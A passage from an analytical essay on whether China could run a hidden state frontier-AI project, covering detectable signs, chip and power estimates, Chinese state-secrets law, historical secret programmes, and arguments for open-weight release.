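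### How Flyorov inferred a secret bomb project

Outsiders have sometimes detected a secret programme from what was missing. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. They reported this in a short note in *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, and expected other scientists to respond.

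By early 1942 Flyorov was an air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh. He went to the university library to look for responses to the discovery and found none. He also noticed that American journals no longer contained papers on nuclear fission, and that the leading researchers in the field had stopped publishing on it. Flyorov concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret because they were working on a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin and urged him to start a Soviet project.

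Flyorov was right. He could draw the inference from a sudden silence because fission had been the most exciting subject in physics, so scientists were very unlikely to have lost interest, and university physicists had every reason to publish. He also knew the field well enough to tell which names and replies were missing.

The method also had limits. Many American physicists had left nuclear research to work on radar, which could have explained part of the silence. The missing papers did not reveal the project's size, location or progress. American physicists had begun withholding papers voluntarily in 1940, when the project was still small and well before the army took charge in the summer of 1942. Historians also doubt that the letter was decisive, because Soviet spies had already obtained British reports on the bomb in 1941.

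### Signs to look for today

A secret AI project would need researchers, chips, electricity and buildings. Signs of any of these could reveal it, but such signs also have ordinary explanations.

| Sign | What might give a project away | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | Several well-known researchers stop publishing at about the same time | Companies also keep methods secret for profit |
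| Staff | Researchers leave their jobs without a known new employer, or stop travelling | People move to start-ups that have not launched |
| Chip purchases | Chip makers produce more than known customers use | Estimates of production and use are very rough |
| Electricity | A new site draws tens or hundreds of megawatts | Ordinary data centres and factories do the same |
| Construction | Satellite images show large cooling systems and power lines | Images do not reveal which chips are inside or what they are doing |
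| Procurement notices | A military or government body asks for unusual amounts of computing | Public notices leave out classified purchases |

Flyorov's sign, a halt in publishing, has become less reliable. Chan notes that American AI companies now share less of their most advanced research, and commercial competition is enough to explain this. A Chinese company that stopped publishing might likewise be protecting its income. If a university group or a state-backed laboratory stopped publishing, that would be stronger evidence of a hidden project, because these institutions have less to sell and their researchers still need papers to advance their careers.

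Following individual researchers would also be more useful than counting papers. Chinese researchers publish so much that the loss of two hundred authors would hardly affect the total. But if most of the people who designed one laboratory's training methods disappeared from papers, conferences and company announcements within a few months, a specialist who knew their work would probably notice, as Flyorov did.

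Staff may be the hardest thing to hide. ChinaTalk points out that China has few star AI researchers, that they know each other, and that many have worked abroad. A secret project would have to recruit from this group or work without star researchers.

The chip programme is a recent example of how long such secrecy can last. Chan cites a Reuters report that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which is needed to make the most advanced chips. According to Reuters, the team finished the prototype in early 2025, under tight security, and the report appeared that December. The project, which involved one building and its specialised staff, therefore stayed secret for most of a year after the prototype was ready, and longer counting from the start of the work.

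### How many chips a hidden project would need

The number of chips a training run needs depends on the total operations, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the developer can use, and the time available. For example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about ten times the compute estimated earlier for the main training stage of DeepSeek-V4 Pro.

Suppose each chip can perform 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly the rated speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C in a number format common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so suppose the developer gets 40 percent of that speed. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. Each chip then performs:

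8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.76 × 10²¹ operations

Dividing 10²⁶ by this number gives about 36,000 chips.

The number of chips needed changes in proportion to the assumptions. If the developer used only 30 percent of the chips' computing capacity, the run would need about 48,000 chips. If the developer could wait 200 days, the run would need only 18,000, which would make it easier to hide.

The calculation covers only one successful run. Developers also need computing power for experiments, failed runs and later stages of training. If these took four times as much as the main run, the whole project would need about 180,000 chips for 100 days, or 36,000 chips for 500 days.

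### China's chip stock and its largest known sites

Analysts compare chips by converting them to "H100-equivalents", named after Nvidia's H100 chip from 2022. The conversion uses only peak speed and leaves out memory and software, which matter a great deal in practice. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts 650,000 Ascend 910Cs as 499,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.77 each. At that rate, the 36,000 chips in the example are equivalent to about 28,000 H100s.

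That study, from the first months of 2026, tried to count every chip available to Chinese users and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The author was 90 percent confident that the true number was between 1.8 million and 4.8 million. The total has four parts:

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
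| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

A secret state project would probably avoid the rented chips, because a foreign data-centre owner could report unusual customers or cut them off. That leaves about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. The example project would need 1.5 percent of them, or 3 percent of the Chinese-made ones.

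Other estimates are similar or lower. *AI chips*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power acquired since 2022 is in China. The 1.8 million chips in the country would be about 9 percent of the world total that ChinaTalk used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, but it counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips. Even if China had half as many chips as ChinaTalk estimates, the example project would need only about 3 percent of them.

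The stock has grown since these counts. Chan reports that Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newer Ascend 950PR chips in 2026 and that Cambricon, another Chinese designer, planned 500,000. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits production, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That is a serious disadvantage in competing with American companies, but it would not prevent the government from setting aside 36,000 chips.

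A large training run also needs many chips in one place, or at least closely connected. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. The better of its two chip types, the 910C, counts as only 0.77 of an H100, so the site must hold more than 100,000 chips. As recently as early 2025, ChinaTalk's Skeptic said that nobody in China was building on that scale.

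Horinger could finish the 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 35 days if all its chips worked on it at 40 percent utilisation. But it has only 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which Epoch AI lists as the world's largest AI data centre. Colossus 2 would therefore have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, enough to finish the same run in two and a half days.

There may be other large sites. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the recorded computing power of Chinese clusters as a lower bound because so much of the country's infrastructure is opaque. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If the claim is true, a company outside the usual list of AI leaders has already gathered more chips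 than the example requires.

People who train models told Asia Society that Huawei's chips are roughly two generations behind the leading ones, and that frontier training in China still relies largely on Nvidia hardware abroad. A secret project would have to give up that hardware for Chinese chips and spend engineering time adapting its software to them, so it might use less than 40 percent of their computing capacity.

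### What size of project could stay hidden

The next table extends the example to other sizes. It assumes 100 days of training at 40 percent use and about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the figure from Horinger. Cooling would require additional power.

| Training run | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of chips in China | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,600 | 2,800 | 0.15% | 6 MW |
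| 10²⁶ FLOP | 36,000 | 28,000 | 1.5% | 58 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 360,000 | 280,000 | 15% | 580 MW |
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.4 million | 1.1 million | 61% | 2,300 MW |

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP could stay hidden because its chips would number far fewer than the uncertainty in estimates of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, a range 47 times as large as the number of chips in the whole project. Customs records also don't match. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

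Investigators would have even less evidence if the project used Chinese chips. Epoch AI's evidence on diverted chips comes mainly from public indictments and journalism. A Chinese state body breaks no American export law by buying from Huawei inside China, so prosecutors would have no reason to bring a case.

In principle, outsiders could find hidden chips by comparing supply with use. If China had far more chips than its known models and services needed, a secret project might be using the rest. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also estimates the total from demand, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which is almost exactly the supply-side estimate. The match makes a huge hidden stock less likely, but both estimates involve so much guesswork that they would not reveal a gap of 28,000 H100-equivalents.

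The project's power use and cost would not expose it either. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, by Chan's figures, and the site's 58 megawatts is about 0.01% of that. At Horinger's cost per unit of computing power, the site would cost about $2.2 billion. DeepSeek alone raised about $7.4 billion in its first outside round, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Satellites could photograph the building, but it would look like many other data centres.

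A project at 10²⁷ FLOP would be much harder to hide, because it would need more than three sites the size of Horinger and about a seventh of the chips in China. Private developers, who are already short of good chips, would notice that Huawei had stopped filling their orders. Outsiders would probably see the buildings too, though they might mistake them for ordinary commercial data centres. A project on the scale of Colossus 2 would be very unlikely to go unnoticed, because it would take most of the country's usable AI chips and force other developers to slow down or stop.

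This allows a better answer to how much the lack of evidence counts. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a project exists. If a large project would have a 90 percent chance of being noticed by now, then seeing nothing should reduce that estimate to about 2 percent:

(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80) ≈ 0.02

If a small project had only a 20 percent chance of being noticed, the same calculation gives about 17 percent, hardly lower than before. These percentages are illustrative, but they show why Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's finding of "no signs" is good evidence against a project that could match the largest American sites but poor evidence against one of 36,000 chips.

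A project of that smaller size could still matter. By its own estimate, DeepSeek came within months of the leading models, and its main training stage took about a tenth as much computing. A secret team with equally good researchers might get close to the frontier, at least in a narrow area such as finding software weaknesses. A team without such researchers would probably achieve much less with the extra chips.

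The government could also avoid most of these signs by using an existing laboratory. In one scenario from ChinaTalk, officials let a private company finish a powerful model, take the full version for government use, and allow the public only a weakened one. Part of the company then works for the state under strict security, while the rest keeps releasing ordinary products. Such a project would need no new building or unexplained chip order, and most of its researchers would stay with the same employer.

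Four ChinaTalk writers gave this outcome odds of 10, 15, 20 and 45 percent in July 2026. They were estimating what Beijing might do once a Chinese company matches Mythos, not whether a secret project already exists. The most useful sign in this case would be a company whose computing power kept growing while its public models fell further behind its rivals', though the company could just be saving its best model for paying customers.

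## The case that a state-led effort would be closed

Many people assume that a Chinese state project to build a frontier model would be secret. They argue that a government would lose more by publishing than a company or university would, that Chinese law already lets officials keep research secret, and that governments have kept strategic technologies secret before. These arguments are much stronger for some kinds of disclosure than for others.

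### What a government would lose by publishing

Scholars need publications to win jobs and grants. A company that releases a model attracts customers, job applicants and outside programmers who improve it. A government gains prestige from a release, but it can fund its next project from taxes without publishing the results of the last one.

A government can also use a model in ways that work only while rivals lack it. If a model finds unknown flaws in software, an intelligence agency can exploit them until the software's owners repair them. Releasing the model would help the owners find the same flaws.

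The value of secrecy depends on how long it delays rivals. Suppose a rival would need twelve months to match a model unaided, but only two if the developer published its methods. Secrecy then protects ten months of the lead. If the rival would need only three months unaided, and publication would cut this to one, secrecy protects only two months, and a modest gain in prestige or trade from publishing might be worth more.

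Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that even a short lead in AI could be very valuable. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in the series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) to the American-led coalition's technical advantage over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He thinks a lead of only months might be decisive if AI systems start to speed up AI research. A government that believed this would have little reason to publish anything a rival could use.

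Others doubt that such a lead is possible. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, traces the idea to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which called it a "decisive strategic advantage". The essay is sceptical of applying the idea to China. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that one country can pull away only if there is a breakthrough it can defend, and there may be none. Chinese laboratories tend to trail American ones by only months, which suggests that either country's lead would be short. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, notes that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on his thesis.

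Even if the sceptics are right about AI, they may be wrong about what governments will do, because a Chinese leadership that mistakenly expected a decisive lead would still try to protect it.

A closed effort would also have to keep its secrets, and a model's weights are easier to protect than the methods behind it. The weights are a file, which a developer can store on a few guarded machines. RAND, an American research organisation, explains in a report on protecting methods that they are far harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Aschenbrenner is more hopeful about keeping methods secret in *Lock Down the Labs*, another essay in the series. He estimates that only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the details of any one advance. He also points to trading firms, which keep their edge even though an employee could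 give it away in an hour's conversation.

A state has tools for keeping secrets that a trading firm lacks, such as background checks by the security services and prison sentences for leaks. But it would struggle to hide a method for long if rivals were working on the same problem. The incentive argument therefore supports closed weights more strongly than permanently secret methods.

### Forecasts of closed national projects

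Aschenbrenner's forecast is mainly about the United States. He predicts in *IV. The Project* that the American government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily. He expects an arrangement closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, in which private companies do the work under military rules, so the government might not own the laboratories.

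He expects a "full-throated" Chinese effort too, once the Communist Party's leaders understand what AGI would mean for national power. It would compete by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States can, and by stealing American methods or weights. He argues for secrecy to protect an American lead from China. That argument applies to a Chinese project only if China would have secrets of its own worth protecting.

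In 2024 he noted that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances, and he predicted that their models would pull much further ahead of open ones. But DeepSeek estimated in April 2026 that its open model V4 was only months behind the leading models. Secrecy about methods had therefore not yet produced the large American lead he expected, at least among models the public could test.

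Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a closed Chinese project in much more detail in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario. They warn that much of it is guesswork. In the scenario, China's leader has long preferred factories to software companies, but in mid-2026 he decides that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI and starts to nationalise AI research. Companies first have to share ideas with each other, and over the following year the best researchers join a collective led by "DeepCent", a fictional company.

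In this story, the collective gets a development zone at the Tianwan nuclear power station, with a huge data centre and secure housing and offices. The collective soon uses almost half of China's AI computing power, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to the zone. By February 2027 the zone has cut its external network connections and divided its staff so that each group knows only part of the work. Chinese researchers share far more with each other than before, but outsiders learn less.

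No such merger was visible by mid-2026, and one that large would have been very hard to hide. The scenario was therefore wrong about the date, though a similar project could still start later.

The American company in *AI 2027* also becomes secretive. It decides not to release a dangerous new model, and only about 200 of its researchers and 50 government officials know what the model can do. The company is still privately owned at that point. In the scenario, developers close their work because the models have become powerful, with or without state ownership.

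*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites growing calls for the American government to start such a project, including a formal recommendation for a "Manhattan Project for AGI" from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The paper argues that American laboratories are almost certainly full of Chinese spies. Chinese officials who feared American spies would have the same reason to restrict access to their own laboratories.

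These forecasts rest on general ideas about how governments behave and on guesses about China's leaders. China's secrecy rules are firmer evidence because its state laboratories already have to follow them.

### How Chinese law makes research secret

The main statute is the State Secrets Law (中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法, 2024). China's legislature passed it in 1988 and revised it in 2010 and February 2024, and the current version took effect that May. The revision kept the original, broad definition of a state secret, according to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024). A state secret is a matter that concerns national security and interests, that an authorised body has classified by legal procedure, and that only certain people may know for a certain time. China Justice Observer's *China Revises State Secrets Protection Law* says the new version emphasises secrecy in technological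 innovation, among other things.

The law has three levels of secrecy. Unless other rules apply, each has a maximum period.

| Level | Harm from a leak | Maximum period | Who can classify at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret (绝密) | Especially serious | 30 years | Central and provincial bodies |
| Highly secret (机密) | Serious | 20 years | The same, and larger cities |
| Secret (秘密) | Some | 10 years | The same, and larger cities |

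These bodies can also authorise other institutions to classify information. Beijing and Shanghai rank as provinces, so their governments can classify research at any level of secrecy or authorise a laboratory to do so.

More detailed rules apply to research. The science ministry and the national secrecy administration issued the Provisions on Secrecy in Science and Technology (科学技术保密规定, 2015), under which officials should classify a scientific matter if a leak could do any of the following:

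- weaken national defence or public security
- reduce the international competitiveness of Chinese science and technology
- hold back the long-term development of the economy and society
- harm the country's reputation, interests or foreign relations.

The second test is broad. Almost any result that put a Chinese laboratory ahead of the rest of the world could meet it, including a better way to train a language model.

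The same provisions bar officials from classifying anything that is already public in China or abroad, anything whose spread they cannot effectively control, or anything that has no competitive value and no connection with defence or public security. Only a result whose leak would do especially serious harm should be top secret.

For AI, these limits mean that officials must decide before release whether to classify a training method or a model's weights. A method that DeepSeek has described in a public paper cannot become a state secret, and officials cannot usefully classify weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

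Suppose a state-backed laboratory wins government money for a new model. Under the 2015 provisions and two later sets of rules, the decision would go roughly like this:

1. The funding body considers secrecy when it plans the research and again when it approves the project. If it classifies the project, the laboratory, the project leader and the researchers all sign secrecy agreements. In principle the laboratory may not hire people from outside mainland China for the work.
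2. When the team produces a result that might be secret, the person in charge of the matter compares it with official lists for the field. That person proposes a level, a time limit and a list of people who may know.
3. The head of the laboratory, or someone the head has appointed, approves or rejects the proposal. A laboratory without the power to classify must protect the result first and then ask a higher body to decide.
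4. If the lists do not cover the result, the laboratory sets a provisional level and has 10 working days to report it. The secrecy authorities have another 10 working days to decide.
5. Officials consider secrecy again when experts evaluate the result and when the funding body accepts the finished project.

A laboratory's director often makes the first decision about whether to classify a result, and no central censor reads every paper. The State Secrets Law penalises both failing to classify something and classifying something needlessly, if the consequences are serious. But a leak is much easier to notice than a paper that never appeared, so a cautious director would probably keep too much secret rather than too little.

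The lists used in the second step are the most important part of the process and the part outsiders know least about. The secrecy administration writes them, usually with the ministry responsible for the field, while the Central Military Commission writes the military ones. The Provisions on Classifying State Secrets (国家秘密定密管理规定, 2025) require publication of the lists only "within a relevant scope", and a list can itself be a state secret. A foreign reader therefore cannot look up whether frontier AI models are on one. If officials added such models to a list, the first public sign might be that state laboratories stopped releasing them.

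The 2025 provisions also require an institution that summarises, combines or elaborates on classified material to classify the result at the same level, even if it has no authority to classify anything new. This rule might cover a model trained on secret military documents, but it would not cover the ordinary web pages, code and mathematics in most training data.

The secrecy laws give the government much less control over private companies than over its own laboratories. The 2025 provisions bar officials from classifying commercial secrets as state secrets, so a company's training method does not become a state secret just because the company hides it from competitors. A company comes under the secrecy system when it takes on classified work. To do so, it must have existed for at least a year and use only Chinese citizens for that work, unless the state makes an exception. The government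 can still stop a private release in other ways, including through export controls.

### What a researcher must clear before publishing

The Implementing Regulations for the State Secrets Law (中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例, 2024) require institutions to review each item of information before publishing it. Researchers with access to secrets must complete a review before they publish a paper, apply for a patent or take part in an academic exchange. The regulations set penalties for managers and staff if an institution publishes a state secret without a proper review.

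For most papers, the secrecy review ends with a stamped form. One Chinese radar journal, for example, uses a one-page secrecy review certificate (保密审查证明, 2024) on which the first author's institution declares that the paper contains no secrets and may be published. The declaration covers the text, figures, data, algorithms and promotional material, and the institution's secrecy office then stamps the page.

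Another engineering journal's submission system will not accept a manuscript without a stamped secrecy review form (保密审查单) or, if that review has not yet happened, a pledge signed by all the authors. Neither form mentions model weights, but the duty to review covers any information that an institution plans to publish, so a laboratory would be taking a risk if it assumed that weights were exempt.

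Under the rules of the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (中国科学院大学), graduate theses should generally be public, with secret ones the exception. A thesis is secret if it comes from a classified project or contains state secrets. The supervisor of a secret thesis must have clearance and must divide the project so that the student sees as little secret material as possible.

Results can also stay unpublished without being state secrets. The science ministry's standard for labelling research reports (科技报告保密等级代码与标识) has five grades. Open reports can circulate in China and abroad, and the top three grades correspond to the three levels of state secrets. The grade in between, "restricted", covers reports that contain technical know-how or sensitive information. The State Secrets Law has a similar category, "work secrets", for matters that are not state secrets but would do some harm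 if released. A laboratory could quietly withhold a training method under either category.

The rules are meant to protect the careers of people who do secret work. Institutions must not deny researchers a prize or promotion because their results are unsuitable for publication, and they must judge papers fairly even if no open journal can publish them. If institutions follow these rules, researchers on a secret project lose less by not publishing. But they still need permission to travel abroad, and for a period after leaving the job they face limits on where they can work.

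These rules would allow China to run a closed AI project without passing any new law, but they do not show that it would want to. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the institutes behind ScienceOne work under the same rules, and both have put models online. Their managers, or the officials above them, evidently did not think the law required them to keep those models secret.

### How five earlier programmes handled secrecy

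The following past programmes were all state projects of strategic importance. They show what governments did when they could keep a technology secret.

| Programme | What became public, and when | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Its existence on 6 August 1945, and the general science six days later | Everything official before the bomb's use, and the weapon's design afterwards |
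| China's bombs and first satellite | Each success within about a day, in 1964, 1967 and 1970 | Weapon designs, and some leading scientists' names until the 1980s |
| China's supercomputers | Speeds and designs of the leading machines from 2010 to 2016 | Official speed scores of the next generation, from 2021 |
| China's quantum satellite | The launch in August 2016, and the main results from June 2017 | Any use by the armed forces or intelligence agencies |
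| China's lithography prototype | No announcement before Reuters reported it in December 2025 | Its existence, its staff and its methods |

#### The Manhattan Project

Scientists were the first to try to keep fission research secret, and at first their efforts worked badly. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, and neither side could stop the other from claiming the credit. In April the group reported that fission releases enough neutrons to make a chain reaction likely.

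Szilard had more success with Enrico Fermi. In autumn 1940 Fermi finished measurements that suggested graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a chain reaction. *Lock Down the Labs* recounts that Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurements secret, but eventually did so. A few months later the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, and the German project turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner calls this the mistake that doomed the German effort.

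Some historians give the episode less weight because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, realised that impurities in the graphite had caused the problem, but army officials thought pure graphite would cost too much. Even so, the episode is a good example of the incentive to withhold results, since publishing a single measurement could have saved a rival from a serious error.

The US Army took over the atomic bomb project in 1942 and kept it secret, even though it employed more than 100,000 people. After the army tested the first bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, it told newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded. President Truman announced the project on 6 August, the day the United States bombed Hiroshima.

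On 12 August 1945 the US government released the Smyth Report, a long technical history of the atomic bomb project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It explained the physics of fission and the main ways to produce uranium-235 and plutonium. It left out most of the chemistry and metallurgy, and how to build the bomb, including the implosion method used at Nagasaki.

The Smyth Report was partly meant to protect secrets. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted a clear limit on what its scientists could discuss in public, and once the report was out they could discuss what it contained and nothing else. Smyth could include facts that competent scientists already knew, or that a small team in a good university laboratory could discover within about a year. This resembles the Chinese rule against classifying what is already public.

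Under current Chinese law, an AI result is secret only if someone decides that it is. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further for nuclear weapons, making information about them secret from the moment it was created, without any official having to classify it.

#### China's bombs and satellite

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 and announced it the same day, with a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. It announced its first hydrogen bomb just as quickly in June 1967. A deterrent works only if other countries know about it, so the government had to disclose that the weapons existed, but not how they worked or who had built them. Deng Jiaxian's role in leading the design of the early weapons became public only in 1986, and Yu Min's role in working out the design of the hydrogen bomb only in 1988.

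China's first nuclear test did not surprise the United States. American satellites had photographed the test site, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk said publicly on 29 September 1964 that China might soon explode a bomb. But American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, and the fallout showed that China had used uranium.

The satellite was much easier to be open about. China launched it in April 1970, and it broadcast the song "The East Is Red" from orbit on a frequency that foreign radio stations could receive. The broadcast was meant to prove that China had reached space, and it revealed nothing about how to build the rocket.

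#### The supercomputers

China's supercomputers became less public over time. The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest computers twice a year by their speed on a standard test, and relies largely on owners to submit their scores. Chinese machines took first place in 2010, 2013 and 2016. The National University of Defense Technology, a military university, built the first two. The third, Sunway TaihuLight, used Chinese processors, and its developers published a paper describing its design.

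The United States responded in 2015 by stopping Intel from supplying processors to four Chinese supercomputing centres. In 2019 and 2021 it added more of the organisations behind China's supercomputers to its trade blacklist. By 2021 specialists outside China had concluded that the country had two new machines capable of more than a quintillion operations a second, which would have put them at or near the top of the ranking, but China did not submit either one.

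China withheld the headline score for its new Sunway supercomputer but published some of the science done on it. In November 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, the most prestigious award in supercomputing, for simulating a quantum circuit on the supercomputer. The team's paper described how the researchers had used the machine and how fast their program ran.

Specialists usually attribute this to fear of further sanctions. A top place in a public ranking would have shown American officials that their restrictions had failed, and might have led them to look for the suppliers. This case is the closest to frontier AI because both technologies have civilian and military uses and depend on advanced chips that the United States tries to control.

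#### The quantum satellite and the lithography machine

The Chinese Academy of Sciences ran the quantum satellite project, Micius, with Austrian scientists as partners. In June 2017 the team reported in *Science* that the satellite had sent pairs of entangled photons to two ground stations 1,200 kilometres apart. *Nature* published two more papers later that year, one on using the satellite to share encryption keys. In September the Chinese and Austrian academies held a video call protected by such keys.

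Secure communication is useful to an army, but the government still let the researchers publish. Publication gave China the credit for being first, which it could get only if foreign physicists could examine the results. It also gave away little, because a rival who read every paper would still have had to build and launch a satellite.

The lithography project had almost the opposite incentives. China says openly that it wants its own chip industry, but it did not announce the Shenzhen prototype. Reuters reported that the team included former engineers from ASML, the Dutch firm that is the only company selling such machines, and that some recruits worked under false names.

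An announcement would have exposed these people and helped foreign governments cut off the supply of parts. There was also little to announce yet, because the prototype could generate the necessary light but had not made a working chip. China might well announce the machine once it can produce chips in quantity, as it announced the bomb after testing it.

### What predicted secrecy, and what did not

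These five cases make states look more open than they are, because a programme that is still secret cannot appear in the table. State secrets can last for decades. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which now protects most online payments. American academics independently reinvented it a few years later and published it, but GCHQ did not disclose its own work until 1997. Public-key cryptography was an idea that needed no factory or test site for a satellite to photograph, and in that respect it is a closer parallel to an AI training method than the bomb is.

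The choice of examples is also biased towards secrecy, because people who discuss secret state projects tend to pick the Manhattan Project for its fame and seldom mention the many ordinary government laboratories that publish every week. Comparing cases can show which features went with secrecy, so it is more useful than counting them, which will not settle the matter.

Governments directed all five programmes, so state control does not explain why some were much more secret than others. Military usefulness explains only part of the difference. The weapon designs stayed secret, but a military university entered its supercomputers in a public ranking, where they came first, and scientists published their work on a satellite system with obvious value for military communications.

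Three other features fit better:

- **Whether disclosure would let a rival copy the result.** Weapon designs and chip-making techniques would save a rival years. A radio signal from orbit or a speed score would not.
- **Whether foreign governments could cut off something the project needed.** China stopped submitting its best supercomputers after American sanctions, and hid a lithography project that depended on foreign parts and experience.
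- **Whether the project had succeeded.** Both bomb programmes were secret until there was an explosion to announce. The quantum satellite is an exception, since China announced the launch before it knew whether the experiments would work.

Publishing the weights of a state-run frontier model would give away more than publishing a description of a satellite, because anyone with the weights could run the model, while a satellite would still have to be built. If the project used smuggled American chips or Chinese chips made with foreign equipment, disclosing the hardware could also reveal supply routes that other governments could cut off. Past practice therefore suggests that the government would keep the weights and hardware details secret, and would probably say nothing about the project until the model worked.

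A closed state-led effort might still announce a success. Test scores would bring prestige without giving rivals anything to copy, although the supercomputer case shows that China may hide even scores if it fears new sanctions. If the government wanted to deter other countries with a model that can attack computer networks, as the security entrepreneur Zhou Hongyi proposed, it would have to let them know that the model existed, but it could do so with a demonstration and keep everything else secret.

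Intern-S1-Pro is the clearest evidence against the prediction that a state-led effort would be closed. A state-backed laboratory released its weights even though they are as easy to copy as any other model's. Copying matters to a government only if it takes away an advantage the government wants to keep. Officials in Shanghai may have seen no such advantage in a scientific model that did not lead the world in general ability, or they may have thought China would gain more if foreigners used it.

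## The case that state backing favours open release

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's release of Intern-S1-Pro suggests that governments can gain from openness as well as secrecy. Some analysts think the Chinese state gains a great deal from open models, in some ways more than the developers do. If so, a state-backed developer may have more reason to release weights than a private company.

Suppose releasing a model would cost its developer 1 billion yuan in lost sales and save other Chinese companies 3 billion yuan. A private developer would keep the model closed. A government that cared about all the companies would see a net gain of 2 billion yuan, and it could pay the developer enough to make release worthwhile.

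The part of this argument about private companies has support in the Chinese press. Caixin Global's *The Real Flaw in China's AI Strategy* (2026) calls the business model behind open release deeply flawed, because a company that gives away its model subsidises its direct competitors. No sensible newcomer would spend billions on building a model when it could use someone else's for free. The article concludes that companies will have to become less open to survive, but the same reasoning suggests that state money could keep models open.

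DeepSeek may be an example. Asia Society reports that the company has no conventional business model and that its valuation rests partly on the expectation of long-term state support. DeepSeek also intends to keep releasing model weights.

### Use at home and abroad

The AI Plus policy depends on factories, hospitals and government offices adopting AI quickly. Open weights make this cheaper and let an organisation run a model on its own computers. A tax office, for example, could not easily send confidential records to a company's servers. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) cites a March 2025 report that at least 72 local government agencies had put versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems.

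Sharing also saves chips, because other developers can adapt an existing model with much less computing power than they would need to train one from scratch. A country short of good chips has a strong interest in avoiding duplicate training runs. The ScienceOne team adapted Alibaba's Qwen3, and so did the Shanghai laboratory when it built Intern-S1, which it later developed into Intern-S1-Pro.

Neither benefit requires the developer to share the model with foreigners. The government could in principle give the weights only to approved Chinese organisations, but if thousands of companies and local offices had copies, one would probably leak. The government would therefore find it difficult to combine wide use at home with secrecy abroad, unless users accessed the model through a website without holding the weights.

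Foreign users bring different benefits. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, models from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, from August 2024 to August 2025, while models from American developers accounted for 15.8 percent. In September 2025, 63 percent of the new adapted models on the site were based on Chinese models. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model.

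Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. One company may download the same model many times, and another may serve millions of people from a single copy. The adapted models are better evidence because someone had to work on each one.

Adapted models also show how a free model can become a standard. Programmers learn how a model family behaves and write software for it, which makes the next model in the family the easiest choice. Some users then pay for Chinese cloud services or chips. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China calls the popularity of these models a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

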